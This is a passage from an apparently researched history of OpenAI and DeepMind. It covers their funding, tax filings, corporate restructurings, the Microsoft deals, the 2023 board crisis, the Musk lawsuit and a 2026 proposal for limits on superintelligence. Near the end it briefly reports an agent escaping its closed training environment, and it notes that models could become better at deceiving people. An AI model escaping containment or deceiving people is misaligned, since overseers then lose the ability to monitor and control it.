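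Hassabis's personal influence may have protected DeepMind's daily research more than the contracts did. When a reorganisation in 2026 removed him from the laboratory's leadership, several engineers told Fortune they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

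### What OpenAI's tax filings show

OpenAI had no owner to lend it money. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that when OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the American tax authority that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or "play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". Its yearly returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show that this plan quickly became difficult to afford.

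| Year | Donations | Expenses | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $6.7m |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $14.6m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $13.2m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | No usable figure |
| 2020 | $2.7m | $13.0m | $0.6m |
| 2021 | $0.003m | $1.4m | $0.3m |

Between 2017 and 2018, OpenAI's spending on salaries fell slightly, but its other expenses rose from about $14 million to $38 million. The most likely reason is computing, since it began training OpenAI Five that year. At first, OpenAI spent most of its money on people, but within two years salaries were only about a quarter of its expenses.

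Reported donations rose by half in 2018, but OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, shows that $20 million of that year's total was a gift a donor had pledged in 2017. If the gift is counted in 2017, donations fell from about $53 million that year to $30 million in 2018, the year Musk left the board. At the end of 2018, OpenAI's assets exceeded its debts by only $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending.

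Some accounts compare OpenAI and DeepMind by their spending in 2017, when OpenAI paid $7.9 million for cloud computing, a little over a quarter of its expenses, and DeepMind spent $442 million. The gap looks like a factor of 56, but the DeepMind figure also includes salaries, offices and everything else. A fairer comparison sets one total against the other, and on that basis DeepMind spent about 15 times as much. (Business Insider converts DeepMind's £333.8 million to $433 million, presumably at a different exchange rate.)

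The difference in spending on computing is harder to measure. DeepMind's expenses excluding staff costs were about £134 million ($174 million), which included professional fees and £8.1 million in grants to universities. If all of it had gone on computing, it would have been 22 times OpenAI's cloud bill.

But OpenAI's bill leaves out the GPUs it owned and understates its cloud use, because suppliers gave it discounts. In draft terms from 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million. At that rate, $7.9 million would have bought about $47 million worth, reducing the gap from a factor of 22 to less than four. DeepMind's figure may overstate its computing, because it depends on what Google chose to charge for its own machines. The accounts show that DeepMind was a much bigger organisation, but not how much more computing its researchers had.

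### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. The non-profit's tax return for that year shows the change in individual employees' pay. The non-profit paid Sutskever $29,167, equal to two months of his $175,000 salary from the year before, and a related organisation paid him another $234,274.

OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited both its mission and its need for capital. A charity has no shares to sell to investors or give to employees. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the returns. OpenAI's non-profit controlled the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. They signed documents accepting that OpenAI's Charter came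 before their financial interests, which included a warning in a large purple box on the first page.

Three of the eight members of the non-profit's board worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including whether to pay investors at all.

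OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the limit once it had returned $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

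The limit of 100 times came to matter, though many people had doubted it would because it seemed so generous. Ignoring later share issues, an investor who bought in when the company was worth, say, $3 billion would reach the limit when it was worth $300 billion, a valuation OpenAI reached in April 2025. Six months later, OpenAI removed the limit in a restructuring described in *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The non-profit lost its claim to unlimited extra profits just as that claim was becoming valuable, and received a fixed share of the new company instead.

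The announcement of OpenAI LP caused an angry argument. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote about it the next day but did not share the post widely for over a year because "lots of people were yelling" (*So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, 2020). Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) accused OpenAI of switching sectors "willy-nilly". The accusation was not quite right, because the non-profit still existed and was legally in charge. The more serious worry, which TechCrunch also reported, was that OpenAI would behave like any other AI start-up.

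OpenAI's rules gave the board unusual powers, but they could not make the directors independent of the company's success. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and the three employees on the board needed the company to raise money. OpenAI also warned that it might change the structure as the world changed.

OpenAI said in the announcement that its daily work would stay the same and that it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI, and it kept to these commitments for about four months.

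### Microsoft's billion dollars

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times what the non-profit received in donations from 2016 to 2021. OpenAI did not publish the full terms, but Brockman described some of them in an email to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune. Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company and had not yet used its right to a seat on the non-profit's board. OpenAI would not reveal the limit on Microsoft's return.

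Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's preferred platform, so OpenAI would pay some of the billion dollars back to Microsoft for computing. The two companies also planned to build supercomputers together. By May 2020 Microsoft had built one for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs, about 17 times as many as OpenAI had owned in July 2017.

Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology OpenAI developed short of AGI. Brockman defended this by saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said OpenAI would license some of its systems to pay for building AGI and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. The board formally had the power to refuse, but using it would mean turning down the company that supplied OpenAI's money and computers.

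Kahn also wrote that the non-profit had been "endowed with $1 billion" and had still needed more. This was a natural mistake, because OpenAI had announced a $1 billion pledge in 2015. The pledge made OpenAI look greedier in 2019 than it was. By the end of 2018 it had received only about $97 million and had spent nearly all of it.

Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who believed Musk and Altman were creating a non-profit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". The founders worried in private emails about who would control AGI, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But the emails also show that they wanted that control themselves, which gives Recht's suspicion some support.

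The best-known criticism appeared in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. She concluded that competition and the need for money had weakened OpenAI's commitment to transparency and collaboration, and that the company protected its secrets and public image much more carefully than its reputation suggested. Many interviewees would speak only anonymously, as at DeepMind.

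OpenAI answered that it had to stay at the front of the field to influence how AGI turned out, and that staying there cost billions. Its Charter had already made the first claim. The cost estimate was reasonable, given how fast the largest training runs were growing, but it was a better justification for raising money than for secrecy. OpenAI could have taken Microsoft's investment and still disclosed its cap on Microsoft's return.

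### Paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its interface to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, fifteen months after saying it would focus on research instead of commercial products. When the free test ended, it charged customers by the amount of text they processed.

OpenAI said it sold access to GPT-3 through the interface to raise money, to guard against misuse, and to let small companies use the model without owning any GPUs. GPT-3 was too large for an ordinary computer to hold, so publishing its weights would mainly have helped organisations with a lot of hardware.

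These reasons were plausible, but they all supported doing what was best for OpenAI's business. OpenAI had no product to protect when it withheld the full GPT-2, but GPT-3 was itself a product, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of the secrecy was about safety. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave it access to the underlying model, while other customers could only send text and receive replies.

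OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 nevertheless described the non-profit's goal as helping humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This wording still made sense for the charity but no longer described the company that employed nearly all the researchers.

### Freedom, secrecy and oversight

Alphabet's funding gave DeepMind's researchers more freedom than OpenAI's could count on. AlphaFold took years and earned nothing in that time, but it didn't depend on donors who might lose interest. DeepMind still had to show Alphabet that it was useful. Hodson describes its carefully managed announcements as partly a way of impressing Alphabet, whose chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was known for cutting back loss-making projects. DeepMind said its software had reduced the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40%. A Google employee complained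 that DeepMind wanted the publicity so it could claim to add value.

OpenAI's donors asked for little in return, except for Musk, who wanted influence over everything. However, their funding could disappear. Microsoft's investment was large enough to pay for training GPT-3, and the agreement let OpenAI choose its own research. The investment also made language models more attractive to work on than a robot hand or a program that played Dota 2, because they could become products much sooner.

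The need for money explained only part of the secrecy. Some DeepMind researchers told Hodson that they needed several layers of approval to submit a paper, although the company sold almost nothing to the public. DeepMind's reason was that careless announcements might frighten people about AGI. OpenAI had planned since 2016 to share less as its systems improved. Both laboratories were already inclined toward secrecy, and commercial pressure gave them another reason for it.

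OpenAI published the names of its directors and the main rules of its new company, while DeepMind kept its ethics board secret. But after 2019, DeepMind disclosed more about its spending. Its accounts still showed what the whole laboratory spent, while OpenAI's returns covered only the small non-profit. The non-profit's return for 2020, the year of GPT-3, lists $13 million in expenses.

Both laboratories tried to limit their sponsor's power over AGI. DeepMind's agreement with Google reserved AGI for an ethics board, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from what Microsoft could sell. The flaw in both was that the sponsor still had a strong claim to everything that came before AGI, including Streams and GPT-3. A laboratory that has depended on its sponsor for years will probably find it harder to refuse that sponsor once AGI is built, when the technology is most valuable. OpenAI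 had the stronger protection, because a non-profit board legally controlled the company and Microsoft held only a minority stake. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for something similar and never got it.

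## What followed, 2020 to 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and DeepMind had many competitors, several of them founded by former employees. Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. OpenAI and DeepMind both published less about their best work, and OpenAI's non-profit held about a quarter of the shares in OpenAI's company. Some of this would probably have happened even without the few people and companies that dominated the 2010s.

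### Companies that former staff founded

In 2020 few people had helped to train a very large model, and many of them worked at OpenAI or for Google. They knew things that no paper contained, such as how to notice early that a run costing millions of dollars was going wrong. When they left, investors were willing to pay for that knowledge.

| Company | Founded | Founders from OpenAI or DeepMind | Other founders |
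|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and others (OpenAI) | None |
| Inflection | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan (DeepMind) | Reid Hoffman |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind) | Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix (Meta, formerly Facebook) |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk (OpenAI), Igor Babuschkin (both) and others | Researchers from Google and elsewhere |
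| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy (OpenAI) | Daniel Gross |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati, John Schulman and others (OpenAI) | None prominent |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | David Silver (DeepMind) | None prominent |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Oriol Vinyals (DeepMind) | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le (Google) |

Anthropic's founders had been behind much of OpenAI's most important recent work. Brown and Benjamin Mann were the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were the first two on the scaling-law paper. Dario Amodei and Olah had led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

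Why they left is not entirely clear. Fortune (2023) reported that several employees, many of them safety researchers, left OpenAI in 2021 because of "cultural and strategic shifts". That description fits the Anthropic group, and the shifts of those years included Microsoft's investment and the sale of access to GPT-3. But Dario Amodei has denied that either was the reason, noting that he helped build GPT-3 and bring it to market. By his account, the group disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop powerful AI safely, and thought it more useful to follow their own plan than to keep arguing about someone else's. He has a company to defend, and blaming commercial products would now be awkward because Anthropic sells them too. Still, his account explains why the group started another laboratory that trains large models instead of a research institute that only studies them.

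Anthropic justified this choice with much the same argument about influence that OpenAI had made in its Charter. OpenAI's founders had set out to be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders to be more careful than OpenAI, and each group created another competitor.

AI companies also attracted more money per person. Google paid about $15 million a person for Hinton's company in 2012. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees and no product when it raised $1 billion in 2024, or about $100 million a person.

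OpenAI and DeepMind did not create all of this talent, though. Sutskever had trained in Toronto and Silver in Alberta, and Kaplan was a physics professor. The two laboratories brought such people together and gave them computers, but Google or Facebook might have done that instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek is stronger evidence that people could start a leading laboratory without experience at OpenAI or DeepMind. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, founded it in 2023 and hired mostly from Chinese universities. Within two years it had a model that competed with OpenAI's. Such experience was still a great help, especially in raising money.

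Control over AI spread less widely than one might expect from the number of new companies. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic. In 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and paid Inflection to license its technology. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted the same freedom, and they too depended on Google for money and chips.

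### Whether the race would have come anyway

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven years after its founders set out to create an alternative to DeepMind. The chatbot ran on a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people could now ask a chatbot instead of searching. This alarmed Google enough that it reorganised its research.

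In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and Google hurriedly announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. In April, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led the new unit, so in one sense DeepMind had won its long contest with Google Brain. But the unit's main task was now to build Gemini, a family of language models for Google's products, and the DeepMind founders' hopes of legal independence were over.

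This sequence supports the claim that OpenAI started the race. Google had the transformer, more chips and more researchers. It had also described a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had not let the public use it. After ChatGPT came out, Dean told employees that a company of Google's size risked more from wrong answers than a start-up did. Without a competitor, Google might have stayed cautious for some time.

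Even without OpenAI, Google would soon have faced a rival chatbot. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, quit Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot. His own company, Character.AI, opened one to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Anthropic also had a chatbot by that summer but held it back, saying later that it had not wanted to speed up a race. Shazeer's chatbot is better evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI, because he had come from Google, while Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI. The wider competition was also older than OpenAI, as the bidding for Hinton's company had shown.

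OpenAI probably brought the race forward by a year or two, though this is a guess. Several companies had the necessary technology by 2022, so it is hard to believe that the race would have started ten years later without OpenAI. But nobody else had built a language model as large as GPT-3 by 2020, and nobody else's chatbot had an effect like ChatGPT's, which suggests that OpenAI made some difference. A year or two could matter a great deal to people working on safety, if they needed that time.

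The counterargument is that OpenAI did what its founders had promised in 2015. If the founders feared a world in which only Google could build advanced AI, that world did not arrive. OpenAI still maintains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But the founders had not explained how several competing laboratories would find the time to be careful.

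### Whether AI research became narrower

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) describes how researchers could abandon other approaches too early if a few rich organisations lead a field and everyone copies them. Once neural networks ran well on video-game chips, their success attracted money, which paid for more data, better software and more chips, and these made neural networks even more attractive. Individual researchers have little reason to keep working on an unfashionable method. Everyone might benefit if it turned out to be needed in twenty years, but the person working on it would be at a disadvantage now.

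To test whether the field had narrowed, Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million scientific papers from the main website where AI researchers post work before peer review. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary. A program then grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers dropped 193 that were too common or too vague to be useful. The remaining topics included medical scans, online advertising and reinforcement learning.

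They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. If each has half the papers, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If one topic grows to 90%, the index falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07. Weitzman's measure would not change, because both topics still exist.

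Diversity rose strongly after 2012 by the first and third measures, as researchers tried deep learning on many new problems, and stopped rising from about 2017. Weitzman's measure levelled off earlier in most versions. Klinger and colleagues checked the result with a different way of choosing AI papers, a different topic program, and a sample with the same number of papers from every year. They generally found the same pattern, sometimes with a slight decline at the end. "Stagnated" therefore describes this better than "narrowed", especially as the number of papers was growing so fast. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection dated from after 2018.

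The difference between companies and universities was clearer. The researchers repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers that involved a company with 1,000 that did not, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure they used. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and making deep learning run on large clusters. Universities wrote relatively more about health, law, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

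A second, less convincing test compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each one published. For balance and the Rao-Stirling index, all twelve estimates show companies as the narrower group, but only three are statistically significant. After adjustment, the narrowest institutions included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford as well as Google and Microsoft. The difference seems to be at least as much between the field's rich centres and everyone else as between companies and universities.

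Companies took part in a minority of the papers, so they could have narrowed the whole field only by influencing others. Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this influence in citations. Papers involving a company had 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. After adjusting for a paper's age and number of institutions, company papers received about 2.5 times as many citations as others. Adjusting for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times, so working on popular subjects explained only part of the advantage. Sixty percent of company papers also had a co-author at a university, often a leading American one.

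None of this proves that companies caused the change, and Klinger and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also concede that some diversity may be worthless, if it comes from academics who lack the skills or computers to use better methods. This has become the most serious objection to their worry. Diversity may have fallen because researchers moved to a method that works, which would be progress. Klinger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that deep learning had important weaknesses and that the field might regret depending on it. Since then, larger networks have done many things that critics thought would need a different approach, including proving famous open problems in 2026.

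That answer is good but incomplete. It shows the popular method was powerful, but nobody knows what the neglected ones would have achieved with the same money. Neural networks had once been neglected themselves. The narrowing also creates a particular safety risk because, as Bostrom had warned, similar systems may share the same faults.

OpenAI and DeepMind are hard to blame for much of this. When Klinger and colleagues corrected their data to count each laboratory separately, DeepMind was among the five companies with the most papers, but so were Google, Microsoft and IBM, which had been publishing for longer. Until 2019 OpenAI and DeepMind also differed from much of the industry in how much effort they put into agents. That work became useful again when developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. Silver founded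 Ineffable Intelligence because he thinks a system should learn mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, and much less from human text.

### The decline of open publication

Companies have become less willing to publish the research that studies like this one depend on. Publishing can help competitors. Google published the transformer in 2017, and within six years OpenAI had used it to build the most serious threat that Google's search business had faced.

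The GPT-3 paper still gave the model's size, design and training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed none of these, citing competition and safety. Sutskever, who had told Musk in 2016 that sharing was right for the time being, told The Verge at the time of the release that sharing so much had been a mistake.

DeepMind also became less open about its research. It described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, then released the code for academic use six months later, after scientists had protested. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and could hold back important papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind replied that its rules still allowed teams to publish. The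 report relied on unnamed current and former employees, but it fits what DeepMind's researchers had said in 2019 about layers of approval.

These two laboratories mattered more to openness than to the choice of topics, because they had raised expectations of openness. OpenAI had put the word "open" in its name, and DeepMind's papers in *Nature* had persuaded many young scientists that they could join a company and keep a scientific career. But companies rarely publish their most valuable methods, and in most industries nobody expects them to. The 2010s may have been the exception, because deep learning was not yet making enough money to be worth hiding.

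Open-weight models are the main evidence that AI developers did not simply become more secretive. Anyone can download the trained weights of such a model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Meta released its Llama models this way from 2023, and Mistral built much of its reputation on open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems, with a paper explaining how it was trained. In August 2025 OpenAI released language model weights for the first time since GPT-2. Google DeepMind offers a family of open-weight models called Gemma but does not release the weights of Gemini.

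Open weights are far better than the interface OpenAI opened in 2020 for someone who wants to use or study a model. They are less useful to someone who wants to know how to make one, because developers seldom publish the training data or the failed attempts. Open weights don't necessarily make research more varied either, since a student who downloads Llama starts from Meta's design. Klinger and colleagues found that companies wrote about shared code relatively more often than universities did. They thought that releasing code encouraged others to adopt the companies' techniques.

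### Who ended up in control

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board tried to use its legal control of the company.

Hoffman, Zilis and another director left the board in 2023, which reduced it to six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Documents from Musk's lawsuit later showed that Sutskever had sent the other three a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

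The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but almost no other power. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had heard the news minutes before the public, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and those shares would be worth little if everyone left. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

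Ten months earlier, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had described Microsoft's latest investment by writing that "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft". This was legally wrong, since Microsoft did not even have a vote on the board, but the crisis showed that it was closer to the truth than the legal documents were. The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees stay, and they could go to Microsoft, which already had OpenAI's models and the computers to run them.

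The directors also explained themselves badly, giving staff no example of what Altman had done, and they had no successor the staff would accept. The episode showed that OpenAI's 2019 arrangement had an untested weakness, because giving employees shares made them allies of the investors. It does not prove that a non-profit can never control such a company, since a board with a better case, or one that made its case better, might have won.

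In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the non-profit would have kept a large stake but lost control. Former employees, academics and others signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which asked the authorities to prevent this. The letter quoted Altman's 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a non-profit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". It also quoted Brockman, who had said the true mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge.

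OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The new company, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The non-profit received 26% of the company, Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at more than $850 billion. At that value, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, ignoring any dilution by new investors, or about 1,650 times the donations the non-profit had received through 2021.

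The non-profit's control over the company is harder to judge. The non-profit still appoints the company's directors, and the agreements with the two states give its safety committee powers that the 2023 board never stated explicitly. But almost all the same people sit on both boards, and the company they run no longer limits investors' profits. The 2019 agreement had excluded AGI from what Microsoft could license, which was the founders' one firm barrier between AGI and their sponsor. The October 2025 terms removed that barrier. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now run until 2032 and include models that OpenAI builds after it reaches AGI.

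### What the verdict in *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk had asked a court to undo much of this. He sued in California state court in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. By the trial in April and May 2026, he wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and Altman removed from its board. The two claims left for the jury were that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves.

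DW reported that the nine jurors were unanimous and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time. According to Fortune (2026), he had three years to sue, so his August 2024 suit could not cover wrongs he had known about, or should have known about, before August 2021. Much of the evidence was older than that. Zilis had told him about the plan for capped profits in 2018, OpenAI had announced the new company in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

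No court has decided whether the founders' promises created a binding trust, or whether OpenAI broke it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations and whether Musk had behaved too badly to be entitled to a remedy. OpenAI had accused him of luring away its staff to build a competitor. The judge kept the danger of human extinction out of the trial, so the case did not test whether OpenAI's structure had made AI more or less safe.

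Musk said he would appeal, and accused the judge of using the jury as "a fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Unusually, the jury was only advising the judge, so the appeal would be against her own ruling. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though it can make the outcome look more legitimate. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2021 is a question of fact.

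The result of Musk's lawsuit is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hold a laboratory to its founding promises, because donors have to sue early, when the harm is still small and the founders can say that nothing important has changed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did by suing.

### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and planned to spend more time on AGI strategy and on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory day to day. He is a senior vice-president who reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Nolan notes that he did not get the title of chief executive.

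Kavukcuoglu was the second author of the 2013 Atari paper and had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he founded the deep-learning team, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. His position differs from that of Hassabis, who was a founder with a Nobel Prize, a devoted staff and a history of bargaining with Google. Kavukcuoglu is a senior manager in charge of Gemini, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, which together make up a large part of Google's AI business.

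Commercial trouble may have hastened the change. The next large Gemini model was months late, Shazeer had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Hassabis may also have wanted to go back to science, as he told his staff, so his move was not simply Google's final victory over DeepMind. But the safeguard of DeepMind's independence had come to depend on him alone, and it ended when he changed jobs.

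### From a promise to stop to a proposal for limits

With so many laboratories close together, the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing was no longer much help. OpenAI came closest to such a step in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. They were looking for new leaders, not carrying out the Charter, and Anthropic declined.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that every leading laboratory make the same commitment. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and a laboratory should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before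 it passes each threshold.

| | The Charter, 2018 | The proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Another careful project is close to building AGI first | A model approaches an agreed level of capability |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing and help the other project | Show that its safeguards are sufficient before going on |
| What other laboratories must do | Share OpenAI's values, in OpenAI's judgement | Accept the same limits |
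| Who decides | OpenAI | Not settled |

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested that the leading developers might agree on how fast capabilities could grow each year. The Decoder reported that they also wanted the public to decide the limits of such systems democratically. The 2026 version of the idea adds a way of measuring progress, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

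Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the number *e* raised to the power of the model's average error. A model with an error of 2.30 has a perplexity of about 10, so it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling a model of GPT-2's size would reduce the error to 2.19 and the perplexity to about 8.9. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

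A number is easier to agree on than "value-aligned", the condition in the Charter. But perplexity does not show what a model will be able to do. Further training by reinforcement learning could make a model much better at programming, or at deceiving people, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity alone would not cover those gains. Laboratories would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data, which is difficult. OpenAI accidentally let test questions into the training data for GPT-3.

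OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to begin, because the other safeguards are of little use if nobody can see when they fail. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes says the whole proposal amounts to saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since the proposal would at least require a laboratory to justify each step in public terms, but it is difficult to show that Downes is wrong until someone names a first threshold.

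The proposal suits 2026 better than the Charter does in one respect. The Charter covered a race with one clear leader, and would have required OpenAI to admit that it was losing. Agreed limits could work when several laboratories are level, a situation OpenAI helped to create. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. It says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause was costly. If so, OpenAI is sometimes willing to stop alone for a while, but the cost gives it a reason to avoid doing so.

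OpenAI would give up less under the 2026 proposal than under its 2018 promise. In 2018 it offered to give up the lead whether or not anyone else made a similar promise. In 2026 it offers to accept limits that others accept too, and such limits also protect whoever is ahead when they take effect. Competitors would have to believe that OpenAI would keep its side of the bargain when doing so was expensive, and it has already dropped its promise to stop competing and the cap on investors' profits.
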